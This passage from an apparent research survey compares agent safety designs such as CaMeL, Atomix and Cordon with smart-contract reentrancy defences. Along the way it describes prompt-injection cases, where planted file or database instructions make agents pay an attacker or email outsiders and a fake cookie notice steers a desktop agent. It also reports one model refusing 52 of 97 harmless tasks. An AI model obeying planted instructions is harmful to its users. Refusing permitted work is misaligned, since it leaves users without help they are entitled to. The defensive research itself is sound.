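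Randori also tracks data more strictly than CaMeL, whose interpreter can fail to label a value as secret when secret data causes the program to skip a line. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" unless an account balance is above a certain amount. Anyone who sees "yes" at the end can tell that the balance is high, but the variable isn't labelled as secret because the line that would have labelled it never ran. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that Randori labels such values correctly.

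No labelling system can protect an agent from a request that gives control to untrusted text. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With CaMeL's policies off, a similar request produced a more general failure. The user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions, so the model wrote a program that, although fixed, could perform whichever tool action the file named.

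Outside text can also regain control of what an agent does when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent collected information about job applicants and passed a summary to an agent that sends notifications. Each agent used CaMeL. The coordinating agent treated an instruction planted in the database only as data, but the summary containing it became part of the notification agent's request. The notification agent's privileged model read the instruction and added a step to its program to email an outsider.

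The proposed remedy keeps instructions and data in separate channels when one agent calls another. Across five models, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and to zero with the separate channels. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these attacks may be too weak to show how much the defence helps newer models.

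Writing the program first is especially difficult for an agent that operates a desktop, because it must plan for screens it has not seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote programs with an average of about 40 branches, many for situations that never arose. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the program takes its branch for dismissing such notices.

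### A fixed program can rely on old information

Controlling who can give instructions doesn't keep information current. CaMeL's labels record where a value came from, but not whether it is still true. A fixed program that checks the calendar and then books 2:00 can still cause a conflict if a colleague books that time in between, even though the calendar is a trusted source and nobody injected anything. The vulnerable sequences that Lilienthal and Hong found in AgentDojo were also fixed lists of correct tool calls.

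Even a message that arrived a second ago may contain a planted instruction. Prompt injection is therefore a separate problem from stale state, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

A fixed program can even make stale information harder to handle. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of their protected agents' failures happened because the model had committed to a program before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if the dates matched.

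An agent can retrieve current data and still act on an outdated plan. In an example from *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026), an agent retrieves the latest saved plan for shipping an order and the latest version of the customer's requirement, then ships the order even though the plan was written for an earlier requirement. The paper proposes recording which inputs each plan depends on and checking them before acting.

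An agent that chooses each step separately can adapt as it goes, but it may not do so. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change during a task, found that models often kept following their original plan. In one case, a model repeatedly tried a route that had become blocked.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Reading untrusted text also gives agents an advantage, because a model can flag a problem that nobody told it to look for. A contract detects only the problems its programmer thought to test for. After the theft in the withdrawal example, the contract owed 100 ether and held none, but no line of its code compared the two amounts.

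One rule that Gadgil and colleagues planted told agents to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out that the rule contradicted another of the user's files, which called for neutral advice, and it never recommended the card. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 often deleted a planted rule to expose keys and wrote a new one against exposing secrets.

But in the single-session tests, Opus 4.7 recognised the danger of the outdated package in only one of ten trials and installed it in the other nine. Even when it noticed the credit card rule, it usually left the rule in place and asked the user whether to delete it. That caution protects legitimate files, but a weaker model could follow the rule in a later session.

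Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured how agents respond to surprising, helpful information by placing complete solutions where agents would find them. On a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of runs on a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that would return the full solution, but it used the command in 0.5% of runs.

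The researchers conclude that agents lack curiosity about their surroundings. Some models may instead have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason raised the rate at which it used the solution on the command-line tasks from 11% to 37%, so the behaviour can change. The tests covered only three families of open models, and an agent that ignores a helpful file might still notice a danger.

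Agents can also be too cautious. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, none of which contained an attack. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised the setting as a test of prompt injection.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent notices that its own task has started twice. They provide evidence that models sometimes catch planted rules, but they don't measure how often a model would stop a double booking or a repeated payment.

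CaMeL loses part of this advantage. Its privileged model never receives the messages, so they can't mislead it, but it also can't detect anything wrong in them. The quarantined model does receive them, but it can report a concern only if the program provides a way to do so.

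## What happens when contract defences are applied to agents

Contract programmers write two defences themselves, the checks-effects-interactions pattern and the reentrancy lock, and the platform provides rollback. An agent developer can copy the first two fairly directly but has to build rollback separately for each tool.

A trip booking shows what each defence can do. A user asks an agent to arrange a visit to Dana on 14 June. The agent places a hold on a flight, reserves a hotel room, and emails Dana the arrival date. It can cancel the hold and the room, but it can't take back the email.

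### Recording an action before sending it

Under checks-effects-interactions, a contract updates its records before it pays. An agent's software can similarly log each tool call before sending it. Databases do this with write-ahead logging, recording each change before making it so that they can finish or undo it after a crash. *LogAct* (2026), which adapts the idea to agents, notes that a database's log has a fixed structure and supports undoing each change, whereas an agent may run arbitrary code with no predefined undo.

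*L3M* (2026) describes agent software that records every model call, tool call and outgoing message before starting it. The software can still crash after it performs an action but before it records the result. If the log shows an email with no result, the email may or may not have been sent.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, produced both outcomes by stopping a program at set points. The action was missing in all 50 trials when they stopped the program between the log entry and the action, and had happened exactly once in all 50 when they stopped it just after the action. The log would have contained the same unfinished entry in either case. On Ethereum, a failed payment can also revert the contract's record, which keeps the record consistent with the payment.

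After a crash, the software described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) either gives an unfinished call the result "outcome unknown, check before repeating" or refuses to continue until a person resolves the uncertainty. It gives the same label to a call that never started. In tests, a command kept running after the user pressed Stop and after a timeout, so a call may also take effect later.

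With such a log, the software can check with the airline and look in the sent mail before repeating either step. The log doesn't show whether 14 June is still the right date, and it doesn't cancel an unwanted hold.

To prevent a reentrancy bug, the record must also be somewhere the second run will read it. In the double booking caused by the preparation tool, the inner loop had its own message list, so it would not have seen a note in the agent's history that the agent was about to book 2:00. The agent needed to reserve the time in the calendar, or in a log that both loops check, before calling the tool.

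Some systems combine the log with a receiver that ignores duplicates. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) points out that this handles held-back and repeated messages but does not ensure that actions at several services each happen exactly once.

### Locking a tool, a resource or a task

A contract's lock covers the functions that check it. For an agent, the developer has to choose what the lock should cover.

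Locking a tool for the length of one call does very little to prevent conflicts between agents. Mohammadi and colleagues had four simulated agents each read the same shop order, pause as if planning, and then change it. Locking each tool call separately reduced conflicts only from 4.97 to 4.91 per run, because each agent released the lock after reading and took it again only to write. Locking the whole workflow removed the conflicts, but each agent waited an average of 112 milliseconds. Agents working on different orders still waited about 45 milliseconds.

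A lock on a resource can be narrower. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest locking files, individual functions in a program, database rows or calendar slots. Smaller units let more agents work at once but need more bookkeeping. Several agents can share a lock for reading, but an agent needs sole access to the resource to write to it.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) has an example that can be applied to booking a trip. An agent reads 14 June from a shared record and spends several seconds drafting a flight request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books a flight for 14 June. Locking the record from the read until the booking would prevent this, but the user's change would have to wait until the model had finished. The lock also wouldn't stop other customers from booking the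 same seat.

Holding locks while models think can cancel out the benefit of running agents in parallel. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten pairs of office and server-maintenance tasks designed to conflict. Standard locking, in which an agent keeps every lock until it finishes, produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after the other. Agents tend to read widely at the start, so each soon holds a read lock on something the other needs to change, and neither can proceed.

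Another approach was to let the agents run freely and restart one whenever a conflict appeared. This was slower than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. With no coordination, the agents were fast but reached a correct result in only 13% of trials.

Khan found more moderate costs. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as running without protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting agents work from a snapshot and rejecting outdated writes added about 8% to token use on one workload. The overhead of locking depends heavily on how often agents compete for the same resource, and every pair in the *CoAgent* test competed for one.

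A lock can also cover the user's task. For example, LangChain's software rejects a second message during a run. For a nested call, the lock has to reject the inner run, as a contract's lock does, because making it wait would cause a deadlock.

Another standard solution is a reentrant lock, which lets the same caller in again and counts how many times it has entered. This avoids the deadlock but gives up the protection, because an inner loop treated as the same caller can still create its own event at 2:00.

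L3M allows an agent only one open model call at a time. This is narrower than a lock on the task, because the agent still handles incoming messages while a slow tool runs. A repeated request for the trip could therefore start work while the agent waits for the airline.

### Labels for tools that are unsafe to re-enter

Pan proposes that each tool's definition state whether the tool is safe to re-enter. For example, summarising text is safe, but opening a database transaction is not. Reading a file is safe unless another call is halfway through writing the same file. Unlabelled tools would count as unsafe, so an author who forgot a label would cause a visible error instead of silent damage.

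These labels would catch an unsafe tool that leads back to itself. But like Pan's check for repeated calls, they would miss the double booking, because the inner loop called a different tool.

The label would have to list what the tool uses. If the preparation tool and the event-creating tool both declared that they might change Thursday's calendar, the software could detect the overlap. CoAgent, the system that Lyu, Zhang and colleagues built, requires each tool to declare the objects it reads and writes.

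Such declarations have to be accurate. When Mohammadi and colleagues made them too narrow, 66 of 200 trials ended in a conflict. Declarations that were too broad caused no conflicts, but they can make agents wait unnecessarily. Simply comparing names also missed 12 of 28 conflicts in which the same thing could appear under different names.

### Atomix: holding back what cannot be undone

An agent's software can imitate rollback in two ways. Compensation performs a new action that cancels an earlier one, such as releasing the flight hold. Staging holds an action back until the software approves it. Compensation can't undo the email, because the software could only send a correction.

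Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, uses both. It groups related tool calls into a transaction, and a small piece of code called an adapter sits in front of each tool. The adapter declares which resources a call uses and whether the action is reversible. Atomix then follows these steps:

1. It gives the transaction a number that marks its place in the order.
2. It runs reversible actions immediately and stores the instructions for cancelling them. It holds back irreversible ones and tells the agent that they are queued.
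3. It records the version of everything the agent reads.
4. When no calls are still running, the surrounding software seals the transaction, so that it can't gain any more reads or actions.
5. Atomix waits until earlier transactions that use the same resources have finished.
6. It checks that nothing the agent read has changed, and runs any extra checks the developer has added.
7. If all is well, it commits, which releases the held actions. Otherwise it aborts, discarding the held actions and cancelling the others in reverse order.

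For step 5, Atomix keeps a marker for each resource, called a frontier. The frontier reaches a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches the resource has finished. A transaction T can commit when

frontier(r) ≥ number of T, for every resource r that T used.

In the trip example, the flight hold goes through immediately and the agent receives the airline's real confirmation, but Atomix queues the email to Dana. If the hotel is full, Atomix cancels the hold and discards the unsent email.

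Suppose instead that the trip is transaction 8 and the user's change to 21 June is transaction 7. The trip can't commit until the change has finished, and Atomix then finds that the agent read the old date. It cancels the bookings, discards the email and starts again with the new date. If the change were transaction 9, the email would go out with the old date, because Atomix guarantees an orderly sequence and booking before the date changes is a valid one.

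Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery with GPT-4.1 on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents. When 30% of tool calls failed, agents with Atomix finished 57% of 30 tasks correctly and without leftover effects. With six alternatives, the rate was between 0% and 7%. But restoring a checkpoint and replaying the task gave a rate of 53%, and the difference between that and Atomix's 57% could easily be due to chance.

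Atomix's advantage was clearer for email. In 500 trials, something went wrong that should have stopped a message from going out:

| Method | Messages sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out. In a test that combined conflicts, faults and confirmations, 84% of Atomix's runs were clean when 10% of operations failed. Three alternatives were statistically tied with it at 79% to 82%, but each had a drawback, such as longer waits or more code. The researchers wrote all the alternatives themselves as simplified versions of existing methods.

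The Atomix paper acknowledges several limits. The prototype runs in a single process, and the paper doesn't claim that every action happens exactly once after a crash. Atomix can't control a tool call that bypasses its adapters. Other people can see a reversible action before Atomix cancels it, so another traveller might find a flight full because of a seat hold that lasts only a minute. If a transaction includes two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail.

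Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test, it let through all 22 invalid actions, and none once the researchers had added a check for them. If the agent misreads the user's request and books the wrong city, the transaction can still commit.

### Cordon: checking the whole task before commit

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) focuses more on tasks whose steps look acceptable separately but do harm together. In its example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are both routine, but the message may reveal the key.

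Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction with three phases:

- **Prepare.** File changes go into a private copy, called shadow state, and outgoing actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which results each later result or action came from.
- **Validate.** Cordon checks this history, the staged changes and the agent's authority against the user's current intent and the system's policies.
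- **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the outgoing actions. Otherwise it discards them. It can also hold an action for a person to approve.

For a transaction T, the commit rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T) and staged(outgoing actions) and recoverable(file changes).

All three conditions on the right must therefore hold before Cordon commits.

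Suppose the trip agent reads the user's passport number to book the flight, then includes it in the email to Dana. Atomix would release the email unless someone had added a check for this. Cordon's record links the email to the passport file, so Cordon can block the email or ask the user.

Cordon is less suited to the flight hold. It rolls back only local changes, such as an itinerary saved in a file. The hold is a request to an outside company, so under Cordon's general rule it would wait in the outbox. Meanwhile, the agent would have no confirmation, and someone else might take the seat. None of Cordon's nine listed rules requires checking that the date the agent read is still current, although validation does refer to the user's current intent.

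Cordon's developers built 45 risky tasks and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45, while Cordon stopped it beforehand every time. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26, and detected five only after the harm was done. Cordon's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks, because its developers designed the tasks around the kinds of harm its rules cover.

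Approving every risky action increased the average task time from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval. Rejecting them all reduced it to 23.64 seconds, because the agent stopped earlier. On harmless tasks from two other benchmarks, Cordon did about as well as the unprotected agent. It scored 90% on τ-bench, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected agent, and both scored 100% on Terminal-Bench.

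Rollback of local changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the task could then continue in all 15 trials. Restoring files with the version-control program Git left new files behind and failed in all 15. When a step was added to delete those files, 12 trials succeeded, and the other three failed because Git did not restore file permissions.

Chen and colleagues limit their guarantees to actions that pass through Cordon and have effects it can observe. Some plugins and outside services don't meet those conditions. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an action it may already have released unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and a person may have to sort out the result.

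Recording where a result came from is also difficult when a model wrote it. Software can record that the model received the logs before it wrote the summary, but the model also received everything else in its history. If Cordon linked each new text to that whole history, almost any message written after the agent had seen a secret would look suspicious.

### Agentic Transaction: committing only validated work

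Database designers summarise their guarantees as ACID, for atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, adapt all four to agents:

| Guarantee | In a database | In the proposal for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All of a transaction's changes happen, or none do | Effects become visible only after the required steps and checks succeed |
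| Consistency | Changes respect the database's rules | The outcome fits the task and the evidence, even if the steps vary between runs |
| Isolation | Transactions running together do not interfere | Agents working together do not disrupt one another |
| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | Committed results survive, with the evidence behind them and the information needed for recovery |

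ACID-Agent is a data-analysis agent that works in cycles. It first explores the data with read-only code, then writes and runs a piece of analysis and validates the result. If the result passes, it becomes part of the agent's memory and workspace. If it fails, the software discards the attempt and tries again, up to twice.

Validation looks for errors, asks a language model to review the work, and estimates whether the evidence supports the agent's choices. For this estimate, a small model calculates how probable it finds a piece of text. For a text of n tokens,

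confidence = exp((log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n),

where each p is the probability the model gives to a token after reading what comes before it. The software calculates this for the important parts of the code twice, with and without the findings from the exploration. If the findings make little difference, the code probably isn't based on them, and the agent tries again. The software also compares the agent's chosen decision with the alternatives it considered.

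Sun and colleagues tested ACID-Agent on KramaBench, which has 104 data-analysis tasks. With the model Qwen3.5-397B, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%, and ACID-Agent cost about five times as much per task as Claude Code.

On the environmental tasks, ACID-Agent's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in its memory and workspace, which is good evidence that discarding them helps. Running Claude Code three times and taking the majority answer scored 75.2% and used more than twice as many tokens as ACID-Agent, so the improvement did not come just from using more tokens.

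In the trip example, this kind of validation might detect that the agent had chosen a flight for the wrong week, which Atomix would not check by default. But validation happens after the agent's code has run. If that code had sent the email, discarding the attempt would not unsend it, and the next attempt might send another. The wider proposal includes compensation, logs and idempotency keys for outside actions, but the experiments covered only data analysis. Sun and colleagues call their results preliminary and list coordination between agents and recovery from failures among the open problems.

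### Staging hides results the agent needs

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues object that an agent often has to see what an action did before it can choose the next one. For example, an engineer repairing a live server system makes a change, watches what happens, and decides what to do next. If the software holds the change back, the engineer has nothing to watch. A private copy doesn't always help either, because nobody can copy a whole live system along with the outside services it depends on.

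Atomix partly avoids this problem by staging as little as possible. The agent receives real confirmations for the flight and the hotel, and it can finish booking the trip knowing only that the email is queued. This approach works less well if the ticket is non-refundable and the hotel asks for the ticket number. The agent can't get the number while Atomix is holding back the purchase, so the developer has to either let the purchase through early or end the transaction there.

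In Cordon, later file reads use the shadow state, so an agent that changes a program can test the new version before anyone else sees it. But for outgoing actions, the agent has only the outbox. ACID-Agent has less need to stage anything, since analysing data mostly means reading files and writing new ones.

CoAgent ranks agents before they start, lets their changes take effect at once, and repairs conflicts afterwards. If a higher-priority agent changes something that a lower-priority one has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-priority agent, whose model decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected steps. When two changes happen in the wrong order, the software reverses and reapplies them using instructions prepared in advance. CoAgent still holds back actions such as emails and payments until all higher-priority agents have finished.

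In the trip example, the agent that changes the date might have priority over the one booking the flight. The booking agent would learn that the date is now 21 June and move the flight, but it could keep its notes about Dana's address. On the ten conflicting tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and used about 15% more tokens. In five of 100 trials, DeepSeek V4 Flash misjudged whether a notification mattered. It is an inexpensive model, so a stronger one might make fewer mistakes.

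*Tracking State Footprints* proposes changing the outside services. A service would accept tentative changes that take effect only on confirmation, and let a program attach conditions based on what it had read. It would also state which operations are reversible and how to reverse them. The flight hold is already a tentative change, since the agent gets a real seat and reference number before anything is final. This proposal is the most complete answer to the objection, but it depends on thousands of companies changing their services, and it still can't make an email tentative once someone has read it.

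### What depends on the model

A reentrancy lock works because the attacker's code can't ignore it. An agent's defence is equally strong only if ordinary software enforces it. Yang and colleagues warn that prompts telling agents to watch for conflicting edits give "limited and brittle guarantees", because they rely on the model to follow instructions.

| Defence | What ordinary software does | What a model has to get right |
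|---|---|---|
| Log of intended actions | Records each call before sending it | Checking before a repeat, unless the software does this |
| Lock | Refuses or delays a second run | Nothing, unless the agent takes the lock itself |
| Re-entry label | Blocks the call | Finding another way to finish the task |
| Atomix | Orders, holds back, releases and cancels actions | Nothing for these guarantees |
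| Cordon | Stages actions and checks them against rules | Nothing for the staging |
| ACID-Agent | Discards failed attempts and limits retries | Judging whether the work is sound |
| CoAgent | Ranks agents, sends notifications and reverses changes | Judging whether a change matters and repairing the plan |

Turn limits, tool fusing and pre-execution validation are also ordinary software. Replay-or-fork needs a small model to compare calls, while verify-before-retry can be a fixed routine or a step the agent chooses to take.

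Even defences that don't rely on the model to behave correctly work only if people describe the tools correctly and every action passes through those tools. A general command line makes this difficult, because one command can read or change almost anything. CoAgent replaces it with tools whose effects are declared. A separate agent writes these tools on request and adds instructions for reversing each change, but it may only look at the system, not change it.

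In a test on 71 server-maintenance tasks, this agent built a library of 25 tools. Agents that used the library completed 63 tasks, while an agent with an ordinary command line completed 45. The restriction evidently didn't make the agents less capable. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tools, which suggested what to check. But a model also wrote the declarations that CoAgent's software enforces, so a mistake in one could leave a conflict undetected.
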